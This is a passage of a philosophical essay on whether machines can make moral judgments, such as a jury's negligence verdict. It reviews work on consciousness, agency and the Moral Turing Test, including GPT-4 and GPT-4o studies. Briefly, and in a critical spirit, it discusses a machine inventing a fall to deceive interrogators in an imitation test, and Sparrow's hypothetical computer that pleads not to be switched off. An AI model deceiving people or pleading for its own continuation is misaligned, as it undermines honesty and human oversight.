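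One of Levy's cases is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who in 1987 drove to his in-laws' home and attacked them, killing his mother-in-law, apparently while sleepwalking. A jury acquitted him. Parks could still do familiar things such as driving, but on Levy's account he couldn't compare what he was doing with his own values. A sleepwalking juror might mumble "careless" out of habit, but she couldn't reconsider if told that the clerk was looking after someone who had fainted.

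The legal scholar Richard Fallon, whom Sheppard also quotes, describes much moral reasoning as an instinctive and often unconscious sizing up of the situation. This is compatible with Levy's view. Levy requires people to be conscious of the facts that give an act its moral character, which they can be without being conscious of each step in weighing those facts.

Levy's argument concerns a function, so a machine that performed that function would satisfy it. He draws on global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported evidence of a shared workspace in language models. Such a workspace is relevant to Levy's argument if it makes information widely available inside a model. The customer's report could then affect the verdict, the explanation of the verdict and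 the answer to a lawyer's later question, as it could in a juror's mind.

The facts that influence the verdict would also have to reach the workspace. In Mayne and colleagues' car dilemma, the sex of the victims changed GPT-5.2's decision, though its stated principle didn't mention sex. Levy holds that people swayed by implicit prejudices they don't know about are not directly responsible for the prejudiced character of what they do. By his standard, a model with a workspace could still fail to be a responsible judge in cases like these.

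Even strong evidence that a model has a workspace would not settle whether it is phenomenally conscious. Such evidence is about where information goes and what the model can do with it, which is access consciousness. A system could conceivably pass information around in the same way and feel nothing. Some workspace theorists think experience is just the broadcasting of information, and they could infer that such a model has experiences. But their inference would rely on their theory, which nobody can confirm by looking inside the model.

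### Shame, pain and moral zombies

Kenneth Himma's argument in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* is about accountability. He holds that a moral agent must freely choose its acts and know right from wrong. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man's outburst isn't his own choice. Knowing right from wrong requires understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles such as the one against harming innocent people, seeing which facts make a rule relevant, and applying the rule correctly in clear cases.

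Himma acknowledges that consciousness is not on this list, but he thinks every item presupposes it. His main reason is that praise, censure and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel such things as pride and shame.

The abilities on the list don't obviously support Himma. Language models already do much of what he describes, and whether they do it consciously is the question at issue. His point about censure is better, and it bears on whether a machine can answer for its verdict. If a court's machine wrongly found the shop careless, the owner could denounce it, but it would feel no shame. Blame has other purposes, though. It can correct future decisions and state publicly that the owner suffered an injustice. A company can admit a mistake and pay compensation, although a defender of Himma would point out that companies include conscious people.

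Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, adapts the thought experiment of the philosophical zombie, an exact physical copy of a person that behaves the same way but has no experiences. A moral zombie would donate to charity or betray its friends as people do, but would never feel empathy or remorse. Véliz thinks we can imagine such a creature affecting others for good or ill, as a hurricane can, but can't coherently imagine it as a moral agent. She regards algorithms as partial zombies because they duplicate some human decisions without feeling anything.

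Véliz reasons that a being must have felt pain to understand what it means to hurt someone. A being that feels nothing also can't value anything, and its "values" are at most items on a list with numbers attached. Without values, it can't act for moral reasons, so it isn't a moral agent. Suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot and steps off when she says it hurts. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain. If Véliz is right, a machine could neither judge by moral reasoning nor be responsible for its judgment, even if all its verdicts were correct.

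Véliz also doubts that the verdicts would all be correct. A programmer might tell a robot not to make people cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer, and the robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. That is a reasonable criticism of handwritten rules, but language models don't depend on them.

Some of Véliz's other observations are also out of date. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that an algorithm can't object to an immoral task. Language models now refuse some requests and often revise an answer when a user gives them a reason. She could reply that they still don't care about the reason, but that reply depends entirely on her premise that only beings with feelings can care.

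### Building an agent without consciousness

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) tests that premise by imagining a team that can give a robot any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. She then takes each capacity that a moral agent needs and asks whether the robot could still have it.

The robot must be able to act intentionally, which on the standard theory requires beliefs, desires and intentions. People have many beliefs that don't feel like anything to have, such as that Switzerland is a country. The robot must also have moral concepts. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like, which Semler thinks it doesn't need in order to know its obligations.

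Next, the robot must respond to moral reasons. If a shorter route home would injure a bystander, it must notice this, count it against the route, and choose differently because of it. Finally, it must understand why some acts are wrong. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account, on which this understanding consists of abilities such as following an explanation, giving one in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling anything.

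Véliz thinks that sympathising with someone's pain requires at least some experience of pain, though not of the same kind. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour, for example, because he has felt other pains. Semler replies that people understand it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they can't imagine what its suffering is like. She concludes that their own consciousness isn't what gives them this understanding.

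That doesn't follow, because people may understand the octopus's suffering by extending to it what they know from their own pain, even if they imagine the details badly. Semler concedes that no known being has moral understanding without any consciousness, and that her claim is partly speculative. She concludes more cautiously that defenders of the requirement still have to explain why a small amount of experience would make the difference.

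In the spill case, it is hard to see what the explanation would be. The jurors need to know how likely a fall was, how badly it could hurt someone, and what the staff could have done. Having felt pain helps a juror appreciate how bad a broken hip is, but she has probably never broken one and relies on what the customer and the doctors tell her. A machine could use the same testimony. Véliz would say that "bad" is only a label to the machine. That may be true, but she would have to show that a machine that applies the label correctly in every case, based on the right facts, still lacks something the verdict requires.

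Gudmunsen considers another argument against the consciousness requirement. People are good at identifying moral agents without knowing who is conscious, so consciousness can't be part of what they are identifying. Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-humans to meet the objection that people do know other people are conscious. But people could identify gold long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, and its atomic number is still what makes it gold. The argument therefore supports judging a machine's agency by its abilities when nothing better is available, but it doesn't show that agency consists in those abilities.

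### Moral agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that a moral agent does not need feelings, thoughts or intentions, a view they call "mind-less morality". They require an agent to be interactive, meaning that it and its environment can affect each other; autonomous, meaning that it can change its own state without a direct prompt from outside; and adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.

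A cleaning robot could qualify as a moral agent. It reroutes when a customer blocks the aisle, starts work at closing time without anyone telling it to, and learns which aisles to mop more often. If its new routine leaves the entrance wet every morning and someone falls, the robot is the source of the harm. Floridi and Sanders would call it accountable but not responsible, because responsibility also requires the right intentions. They think people can deal with such an agent by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it.

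Véliz objects that identifying something as a moral agent can't be separated from holding it responsible. She also points out that tornadoes operate without human help, so autonomy can't make something a moral agent. The tornado comparison counts only against using autonomy as the sole criterion, since a tornado doesn't learn from what it hits. But her objection about responsibility is fair if the question is who will answer to the customer. The shop can learn what to repair by tracing the fall to the robot's routine, but that doesn't give the customer anyone who can accept blame or justify the decision.

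Under Floridi and Sanders's definition, a program could count as a moral agent without ever having made a moral judgment. Suppose a program returned verdicts at random and learned to return more of whichever kind kept the court's queue short. It could meet all three criteria and cause a great deal of injustice. Meeting the definition is therefore no evidence that a machine reasons morally.

### Acting for the right reasons

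Misselhorn's two dimensions of agency, being the source of one's acts and acting for reasons, set a higher standard. It is unclear whether a machine is the source of its verdicts, because its designers chose the training that produced its standards. People also get their standards from others, but they can later reject them. Gudmunsen thinks that artificial systems can be autonomous or respond to moral reasons, but normally not both at once. A system that takes its moral views from people is deferring to them, and one that doesn't has no obvious way to acquire any. He suggests that artificial organisms might evolve both capacities, as humans did.

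In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), which is mainly about weapons, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that making the right decision isn't always enough, because the reasons for it can matter too. If a soldier volunteers for a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group, there is something wrong with what he does, and with sending him, even if he kills only people whom the laws of war allow him to kill. They also argue that acting for a reason takes either a belief and a desire, or the ability to treat a consideration as counting in favour of an act. They think machines have neither, so a machine can't act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing.

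The same concern arises in court. Suppose the shop was careless, but a juror votes against it because she dislikes the owner's religion. The owner deserved to lose, but she can still complain that this juror didn't judge her conduct. She could make the same complaint about a verdict that depended on a coin toss. The argument therefore bears on how a machine reaches its verdict, and on whether losing parties have a right to more than the correct result.

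However, a machine that acts for no reasons differs from a juror who acts for bad ones. The machine has no contempt for the owner, and a court can rerun the case to check that her religion made no difference. Semler objects to the claim that machines can't act for reasons at all. She thinks a robot acts for a moral reason if it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps because of this. In her thesis, she denies that present systems have beliefs or desires, so she and Purves would agree about today's machines but disagree about what future ones could do.

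### Standing behind a verdict

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, thinks that engineers have misunderstood ethics. He imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. With further treatment the father would probably live another ten years in reduced health. Without it he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam asks a phone app that accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its suggestion and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks it is sensible to use an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, or to trust a mechanic about a car, but that Adam is hardly thinking.

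Sparrow takes the explanation from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Someone else can do a mortgage calculation for you because it is the same problem for anyone who attempts it, but Adam's dilemma is his own, and any remorse he later feels will be about his decision, not the app's. Sparrow still thinks that Adam can get the answer wrong, which is why the decision is hard, and he doesn't infer that ethics is a matter of opinion.

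Sparrow also argues that the force of moral advice depends partly on who gives it. A sentence that is profound when a wise person says it may be banal on a tea towel, because her life shows that she understands it and can stand behind it. A machine has no such life, and no face or body that would let people tell real remorse from pretended remorse. He concludes that machines can't be moral and that designers and users remain responsible for what the machines do.

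Much of this is persuasive for Adam, but a juror's position is different. The shop's owner usually knows nothing about the jurors' lives. She hears their verdict from a foreman who gives no reasons, and she can't tell which of them are wise. The verdict's authority comes from the jurors' office and the trial procedure. Jurors also judge someone else's conduct, whereas Adam has to decide what to do himself. Part of Sparrow's point still applies to jurors, though. A juror who copies her verdict from an app has not done what the court asked, even if the app is right, because the court asked for her own judgment.

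### Whether judging takes an agent

A court verdict has two separable parts, the evaluation that the shop was careless and the order that it pay. The evaluation can be correct, and can rest on the facts that matter, even if whoever produced it could not be blamed for a mistake. An anonymous reader's opinion of the spill is a moral judgment even if nobody will ever ask her to defend it. But the order takes the owner's money by force, so someone has to be answerable for it.

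In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers propose treating computers as surrogate agents, like lawyers or stockbrokers, who act for a client within a role and whom the client can sue if their work falls below a certain standard. The standards of diligence for computers would perhaps be settled before the machines go into operation. A court could then use a machine as it uses a clerk who drafts opinions, and a judge would answer for the result.

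The arrangement is convincing only if the judge considers the draft. If she signs two hundred a day without reading them, she is legally answerable but can't tell the owner why the shop was careless. Semler goes further and argues that delegating moral decisions to present systems is wrong even if their outputs are reliable and accurate. In her view, what ought to be a moral action becomes mere behaviour, because the machine isn't an agent and nobody else makes the decision. Her objection is strongest where the machine's output is final. If a judge reads the machine's reasons, checks them against the evidence and makes up her own mind, the decision is still her moral action.

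Véliz has a practical worry that if we treat the machine itself as answerable, people could blame it to avoid blame themselves, and those who designed or commissioned it would have less reason to be careful. Locking a robot in a cell would only be for show, since it can't value its freedom. This is a good reason not to let a machine take the blame, but it doesn't show whether the machine's evaluation of the shop was sound.

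Proof that a machine is a moral agent would not establish that it should judge. Semler points out that if robots became moral agents without consciousness, people who object to robot judges would need a new argument for why a conscious agent should make the decision. One possible argument is that the owner should face someone who knows what it is like to lose a business. Another is that citizens should judge one another, which would exclude even a perfect machine.

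### Jurors as moral agents and citizens

Sheppard reports that some legal scholars describe jurors as moral agents, who decide for themselves what is right and act on reasons they believe justify the decision. American law does give them a great deal of freedom. Legislatures have mostly left the reasonable person test alone, and a judge decides the question of carelessness instead of the jury only if there is no genuine dispute of fact and the law clearly favours one side. Jurors may even excuse a defendant's violation of a safety statute if he made a reasonable effort to comply.

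Sheppard finds this puzzling if the test is meant to produce the outcomes that legislators want, because jurors have so much room to produce others. He thinks the better explanation is participatory democracy, the idea that citizens should take a direct part in decisions that affect their lives. The legal historian Akhil Amar argues that prominent lawyers at the American founding saw the jury as a way for the people to share control of the courts. In *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975), a case about criminal juries, the Supreme Court called community participation critical to public confidence in the fairness of the system.

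But participation alone doesn't explain why jurors get a test, since courts could simply ask them whether the defendant should be liable. Sheppard suggests that the test gives their discussion just enough structure to become an exchange of reasons, because they have to think about a reasonably prudent person instead of themselves. He supports this with a 2008 experiment by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely, in which people who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a later task. This is weak support, since many laboratories repeated the experiment in 2018 and together found no such effect. Sheppard also cites Judge Richard Posner, who thought deliberative democracy was as unrealistic as rule by Plato's philosophers.

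Sheppard concludes that replacing jurors with a machine takes away citizens' part in the decision. Better data and programs can reduce the machine's errors, but they can't restore that part. The loss would be the same if the machine were conscious and a moral agent, because a robot that felt remorse and reasoned impeccably would still replace twelve citizens.

How much would be lost by replacing jurors with a machine depends on how much they participate now. Most negligence claims settle before a jury hears them, and many countries never use juries for them. England largely replaced juries in these cases with judges sitting alone in the twentieth century. An American state that did the same would lose jurors' participation as completely as one that installed a machine. But its judges would still be citizens, and the shop's owner could ask one to explain why 25 minutes was too long.

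## The Moral Turing Test and its results

People who disagree about consciousness and agency will also disagree about which machines can make moral judgments. Alan Turing faced a similar problem in 1950, when he asked whether machines can think. He called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden human and a hidden computer and tries to identify the computer. Turing predicted that by about the year 2000, average interrogators would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes.

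### Restricting the conversation to morality

In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted Turing's imitation game to test moral judgment. They faced a difficulty because examiners need a standard of good judgment to certify a machine as a good moral judge, and a utilitarian and a Kantian could reach opposite conclusions about the same machine.

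The three philosophers proposed to avoid such disagreements by restricting Turing's test to conversations about morality. The interrogator only has to decide whether she is talking to a machine, not whether the machine holds the right ethical theory. Stahl quotes them as saying that if interrogators "cannot identify the machine at above chance accuracy", the machine is a moral agent by this criterion.

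*Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* (Thomas and Hussain, 2023) explains that the participants have the same roles as in Turing's game. An interrogator might describe several situations in which Mr X lies and ask whether each lie was wrong. In the spill case, she could ask both parties whether 25 minutes was too long, then mention that the clerk was looking after someone who had fainted, and see how each responds. She could not follow up in this way if she had only a single written answer from each.

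Whether a machine passes the Moral Turing Test depends on what the interrogator may ask about. In *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing*, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015) discuss how to build a machine that could pass, starting from the logician Arthur Prior's view that anyone with a complete description of the situation and a complete set of moral rules could automatically derive a present obligation. Nobody has either, so they think engineers should aim at a limited domain. They expect that people will always be able to find cases outside that domain where the machine fails. For example, a program might pass if interrogators asked only about wet floors, but fail if they asked about a broken promise.

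### How many correct guesses beat chance

An interrogator who can't tell the two parties apart has a 50% chance of picking the machine. But guessers rarely score exactly 50%, so the tester has to decide what score is too high to attribute to luck.

Suppose the interrogators make 100 independent identifications. If they are guessing, the number of correct identifications has a mean of 100 × 0.5 = 50 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. Guessers would get 58 or more right in 6.7% of such tests, and 59 or more in 4.4%. The interrogators therefore need at least 59 correct identifications to beat chance at the one-sided 5% level, and the machine passes if they get 58 or fewer.

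Passing doesn't prove that interrogators can't tell the machine from the human. The table shows how often the machine would pass even if they could pick it out 55% of the time.

| Identifications | Correct answers needed to beat chance | How often the machine passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 98% |
| 100 | 59 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 7% |

A developer could therefore improve her machine's chances of passing just by running a small test. To show that people can't tell the difference, or hardly can, the tester has to say in advance what advantage over guessing is too small to matter, then show that the interrogators' advantage is smaller than that. If the tester is willing to ignore any accuracy below 55%, the interrogators must be right no more than 46 times out of 100, or 523 times out of 1,000.

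Very low scores raise a different problem. Interrogators who are right only 30 times in 100 can evidently tell the human and the machine apart, but they mix up which is which. The machine still passes by Allen, Varner and Zinser's criterion, because 30% isn't above chance.

The calculation also assumes that the identifications are independent. If 100 people read the same answer and one odd phrase reveals its source, the tester has 100 identifications but evidence about only one answer.

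### A machine that answers too well

Allen, Varner and Zinser worried that their test rewarded the ability to talk about morality. They considered an alternative in which the interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of things that a human and a machine have actually done, with anything that would identify them removed. (Thomas and Hussain object that a description still isn't a performance. Whether passing any version would show moral agency remains in dispute: Bohn, in *The Moral Turing Test*, defends the test, and in 2025 he published a further reply.)

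But a machine could fail this version of the test by behaving better than people do. Suppose the descriptions cover a year of spills in two shops. In the first, the cone always goes out within a minute, while in the second it usually does, but not on Friday evenings. An interrogator would easily guess that the machine was in the first shop, so the machine would fail.

The three philosophers therefore suggested the comparative Moral Turing Test. The interrogator says whether one of the two agents is less moral than the other, instead of trying to identify the machine. The machine passes if interrogators don't report it as the less moral one.

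A machine can pass the comparative test and fail the original, for example if judges prefer its answer in every pair but also recognise it every time. The opposite could happen if a machine gave slightly worse advice than a person but wrote in an ordinary style. Judges who didn't know what kind of mistake to expect from a machine might rate its advice lower and still have to guess which advice came from it.

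The original test was attractive partly because it was meant to avoid disagreements between moral theories. The comparative version allows them again, since an interrogator needs a moral standard to judge which agent is less moral, and a utilitarian and a Kantian may disagree about the result.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm think that matching human beings is too low a bar, because people are fallible and we want machines to be more reliable. They describe the comparative test as a way to find out which agent is "unfailingly more moral" over a range of situations. That standard is much stricter than being no worse on average. A machine could give better verdicts than a jury in 99 cases and still fail to meet it if, in the hundredth, it excused a shop that had ignored three warnings.

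### The Turing Triage Test

The test in Sparrow's *The Turing Triage Test* has a similar name but concerns a different question. The reader imagines being the senior medical officer of a hospital that has lost most of its power and has only enough electricity to keep one of two patients on life support. The officer must choose which one. Later, the hospital's diagnostic computer, which can converse like a person, begins to draw power that the surviving patient needs. Switching it off would destroy it, and it pleads to go on existing.

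According to Sparrow, machines will have the moral standing of persons when the second choice is the same kind of dilemma as the first, so that it could sometimes be reasonable to save the machine and let the patient die. He argues that if being a person means having certain mental capacities, future machines will probably pass the test, and he takes this as a reason to reject that account of persons. On the account he prefers, remorse, grief and sympathy are central to our idea of a person, and machines can't pass until they have bodies and faces as expressive as human ones. He returned to the test in *Can machines be people?* (Sparrow, 2012).

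The Triage Test is about what people owe to a machine, whereas the Moral Turing Test is about how well a machine discusses morality. The medical officer would face a real dilemma over a newborn baby on life support, even though the baby can't judge anything. Even if a machine judged the spill flawlessly, people might have no reason to save it from a power cut.

### GPT-4 against the best student answers

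*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports a modified version of both the original and the comparative test, in which people read short written evaluations instead of talking to anyone. The researchers knew of no earlier systematic trial of either test.

The evaluations covered five moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or shooting a dog, and five breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each act was or wasn't wrong. Trained raters then picked the best student answer for each act. GPT-4 received the same question with a limit of 600 characters, and the researchers kept its first answer. They corrected the grammar in both the student and GPT-4 answers where necessary and deleted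 phrases like "In my opinion", which began almost all of GPT-4's answers.

On the robbery, for instance, the student wrote that the man had harmed his victim whether or not he fired, and that he had robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, and that spending the money on drugs would prolong a cycle of addiction and harm.

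The researchers analysed the responses of 286 adults, recruited to represent the American population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants first compared the two answers in each pair on ten qualities, without knowing that a machine had written any of them. For each quality, they could choose either answer or say they had no preference. The table shows how many more times the average participant chose GPT-4's answer than the student's on each quality, across the ten pairs.

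| Quality | Average margin for GPT-4, out of 10 pairs |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Participant agrees with it more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fairer | 1.12 |
| From a better person | 1.08 |

A margin of 2 means, for example, that a participant preferred GPT-4 in five pairs, the student in three and neither in two. The researchers found no reliable difference on the remaining qualities of compassion, emotion and bias. They describe the overall effect as large because most participants leaned the same way, but the typical participant's preference was modest. GPT-4 clearly passed the comparative test, since participants didn't rate its answers as morally worse than the students' on any of the ten qualities.

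Before revealing that a machine was involved, the researchers asked who might have written the passages, and only seven people suggested an AI. The researchers then explained that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, showed the pairs again and asked participants to identify the chatbot's answer. They had predicted that people would do no better than chance, but participants were right about 71% of the time on average, so GPT-4 failed the original test. Accuracy ranged from 58% for the evaluation of a man who set a fire to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a store, and it was reliably above chance for nine of the ten pairs.

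Participants' accuracy in recognising GPT-4 was not significantly related to their age, education, politics or recent experience with language models. Their willingness to consult a chatbot about a moral question averaged only 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, although most of them had just preferred a chatbot's evaluations to a student's.

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have identified GPT-4's answers because they were better, as Allen, Varner and Zinser feared could happen. The study's results offer weak evidence against this, since it used only ten pairs of answers. Participants preferred GPT-4's answers by a larger margin on moral wrongs than on breaches of convention, but they were slightly worse at identifying them on moral wrongs (about 70% against 73%). If quality had been the main clue, identification should have been easier where the difference in quality was greater.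 Participants also had simpler clues. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, and when participants chose from a list of differences they had noticed, 70% selected length and 70% selected word choice.

The study also can't show how GPT-4 would do in a conversation, where an interrogator can ask more about a weak point. The researchers also didn't ask GPT-4 to pretend to be human, which a machine in Turing's game is supposed to do. The results are good evidence about how Americans react to these ten answers, but much weaker evidence about GPT-4's moral writing in general, because the number of participants doesn't make up for the small number of texts.

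### What people think of answers they attribute to a machine

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, used far more texts. They took 60 scenarios from earlier research by Joshua Greene and colleagues and collected 30 human and 30 machine answers to each. Some scenarios raised no moral question, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting the runaway boxcar, or personal ones, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop it. Each answer was a yes or no with a written justification.

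The machine answers came from two GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and its successor text-davinci-003. A new group of 230 people, who knew that some answers were machine-made, then rated about 46 answers each. They guessed whether a human or an AI had written each answer, and said whether they agreed with its verdict and with its justification. They earned five cents for each correct guess.

| Machine answers mixed with human ones | Raters | Sources identified correctly |
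|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 77 | 64% |
| text-davinci-003 | 76 | 71% |
| text-davinci-002, edited to look human | 77 | Below 60%, but above chance |

So the newer model was easier to recognise than the older one. Garcia and colleagues describe it as more pedantic and repetitive, with a habit of restating the question. Asked whether to leave a man by the roadside to protect a car's leather upholstery, it repeated nearly all of the question before explaining that human life matters more than possessions. Raters also tended to attribute answers containing words like "additionally" to an AI, and answers that used the first person to a human.

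For the third group, the researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers, add a few typing errors and imitate human examples. The edited answers fooled more raters, but not enough to pass. With about 3,500 identifications, any accuracy above roughly 51.4% would be significantly better than chance, if the identifications were independent. The same answers might well have passed in a test with 100 identifications.

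Garcia and colleagues also asked raters how much they agreed with human and machine answers, without telling them the source of each. Raters agreed more with the human answers when the scenario raised no moral question, and more with the machine answers in personal dilemmas. Their agreement did not differ significantly in impersonal dilemmas. The researchers suggest that people may prefer more deliberate reasoning when the stakes are high. But the agreement score averages agreement with the verdict and with the justification, so raters may have preferred the machines' verdicts rather than their reasoning.

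In all three kinds of scenario, raters agreed less with answers they thought a machine had written, whether or not one had. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. They also mention another possible explanation, that people who agree with an answer may be reluctant to credit a machine with it and so decide that a person wrote it. Because raters decided for themselves who wrote each answer, the experiment can't separate these explanations. A researcher could do that by showing everyone the same answer and telling a random half that an AI wrote it.

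If the bias is real, it matters for a court. The shop's owner would presumably know that a machine had judged her, and she might reject reasons she would have accepted from a person, even if people in a blind comparison preferred the machine's evaluation of the spill to a juror's.

### Against a professional adviser

The students in Aharoni and colleagues' study were beginners in philosophy, and the researchers suggested that trained ethicists would make the test harder. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion, Debanjan Mondal and colleagues made such a comparison between advice from GPT-4o and advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions.

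Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's, so GPT-4o did at least as well as a professional by the standard of the comparative test. In a separate study, Americans also rated an earlier GPT model's moral justifications above those written by a representative sample of Americans.

The study measured perceived expertise, as its title indicates, and a panel of other ethicists might have ranked the answers differently. The ratings also don't cover some of a columnist's aims, such as keeping half a million readers interested in one person's family quarrel. Even so, a columnist is a much harder comparison than first-year students, which makes it hard to attribute the earlier result to bad writing by the students.

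### Newer models

The newest model in these three experiments, GPT-4o, came out in May 2024, and developers have since released several generations of more capable models. Without new trials, we can't know whether the identification rates of 64% and 71% hold for current models. They may be too high, or too low if newer models have a more recognisable style, as text-davinci-003 did.

Research with somewhat newer models suggests that the choice of cases would matter a lot. In the 2025 experiments by Kilov and colleagues, models were better than lay people at identifying morally important features, but lost that lead when the stories no longer made those features obvious. Aharoni and colleagues' scenarios resemble the easier stories because they contain few irrelevant details. Almost everything in a sentence about a robbery at gunpoint matters to the judgment, whereas an account of a spill might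 include irrelevant details such as the price of rice.

The most informative result on live conversation comes from the ordinary Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time, far more often than the 50% expected by chance. Without that instruction, they took it for the human 36% of the time.

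Those conversations could be about anything, so they don't show that GPT-4.5 would pass when questioned only about morality. But they do show how much the result can depend on a machine's instructions, since changing them was enough to make the same model pass instead of fail. Aharoni and colleagues let GPT-4 write in its usual manner, and they note that judges might not have recognised it if it had been asked to imitate a person.

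In a moral conversation, though, imitation could make the answers worse. To sound like a typical student discussing the robbery, GPT-4 might have had to leave out the victim's autonomy and give one reason instead of three. Similarly, a machine asked about the spill might be more likely to pass the original test if it mentioned the customer's warning but not the clerk or the person who had fainted. The same omission could make it fail the comparative test.

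## What passing the Moral Turing Test would show

Stahl thought the Moral Turing Test was a useful way to move the debate forward, but he doubted that a pass would mean much, partly because a human might fail. Observers may disagree about whether the same behaviour is moral, and some people whom others consider decent are bad at arguing.

Under Allen, Varner and Zinser's rules, a human can't fail, because she is only there for comparison. Stahl must have had a looser version in mind, in which an observer talks to a participant and decides whether it is a moral agent. But his doubt is also a problem for the stricter version. If the human argues badly, the interrogator may mistake her for the machine, and the machine then passes because of her poor arguments.

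He also pointed out that the test measures how well a machine argues, not how it acts. A machine that convinced every observer of its powers of moral reasoning might still act badly. This is Thomas and Hussain's main complaint, since they think morality is mostly about what people do and that it doesn't matter how well they talk about it. The objection is serious if the machine is going to run the shop, but less so if it is going to judge the shop's conduct, because judges largely give verdicts and reasons for them. Even so, a machine could discuss negligence sensibly with an examiner and then decide a thousand cases carelessly.

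### Whether the prediction failed

In 2004 Stahl thought it improbable that a machine would pass the test "any time soon", and his prediction held for about twenty years. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then did well enough to meet the standard of the comparative test. These results don't strictly refute his prediction, because GPT-4 failed the original test and neither trial was a conversation.

In the same paper, Stahl conceded that he saw "little if any difference" between the moral test and the ordinary Turing Test, and no good reason to think that a computer could pass the ordinary one and fail the moral one. This causes him more difficulty because GPT-4.5 has since passed the ordinary test, at least when it was instructed to play an introverted young person.

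He may have conceded too much. Interrogators in the ordinary test can ask about morality, but most probably chat about other things. They correctly identified GPT-4.5 as the machine only about 27 times in 100. If 10 of 100 interrogators had asked moral questions and all 10 had caught the machine, the other 90 would have needed only 17 correct answers to produce the same total. A machine could therefore fail every moral conversation and still pass the ordinary test comfortably.

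Stahl's prediction has held up better than the reasoning behind it. Stahl thought that to hold such a conversation, a computer would have to understand what goes on inside moral agents, how people come to hold one another responsible, and what morality their society accepts. Language models now write about all three subjects well enough that people prefer their answers to a student's. Any understanding the models lack is evidently not needed to write a short answer.

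Stahl's doubts about conduct and the choice of observer don't depend on computers failing the test, so they would still apply if one passed. The same is true of his last doubt, that a pass would only start another debate about the machine's status. Responsibility would also remain a separate question, because he thought there might be good reasons to hold a computer responsible even though it was not a moral agent.

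A debate about machines' moral status has begun, but like Sparrow's Triage Test, it is mostly about what people may owe them. Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status* mentions both a language model passing the ordinary Turing Test and the appointment of an AI welfare researcher at Anthropic, which develops language models.

### What imitation rewards

In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) object to any moral evaluation based on imitation, even one in which judges compare accounts of actions instead of conversations. They think such a test is open to deception, lets poor reasoning pass, and can accept worse conduct than the machine is capable of.

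The risk of deception is easiest to see in conversation. Suppose an interrogator asks both parties whether they have ever slipped on a wet floor. A machine that truthfully says it has no feet will be identified, but it may avoid detection if it invents a fall. Honesty is then a handicap in a test of morality. A defender could reply that this is no more a lie than a bluff in poker, since the interrogator knows that one party is pretending. That seems fair, but then the interrogator learns nothing about whether the machine is honest outside the game.

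Poor reasoning can pass the test because people often reason poorly too, or because it is well written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published response to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the apparent moral superiority of GPT-4's answers to their style. If that explanation is right, a machine could pass the comparative test by writing well about the victim's autonomy without weighing the considerations any better than the student did.

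The comparative version of the test answers most of the complaint about using flawed people as the standard. It also removes much of the worry about deception, although a machine could still write whatever it expected the judges to like. The worry about reasoning remains just as strong, because in both versions the judges see only the machine's output.

### Opening the process to inspection

Arnold and Scheutz propose verification instead of the Moral Turing Test. Designers would build a system that explicitly represents the norms it uses to make decisions, so that anyone inspecting its reasoning could reliably predict its behavior.

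The Andersons' program for patients who refuse treatment comes close to this. An inspector can read the rule it learned and can run every case, because only 18 are possible. If she thinks the rule gives too little weight to autonomy, she can point to the case where this happens, and the designers can change the rule before the program is used with patients.

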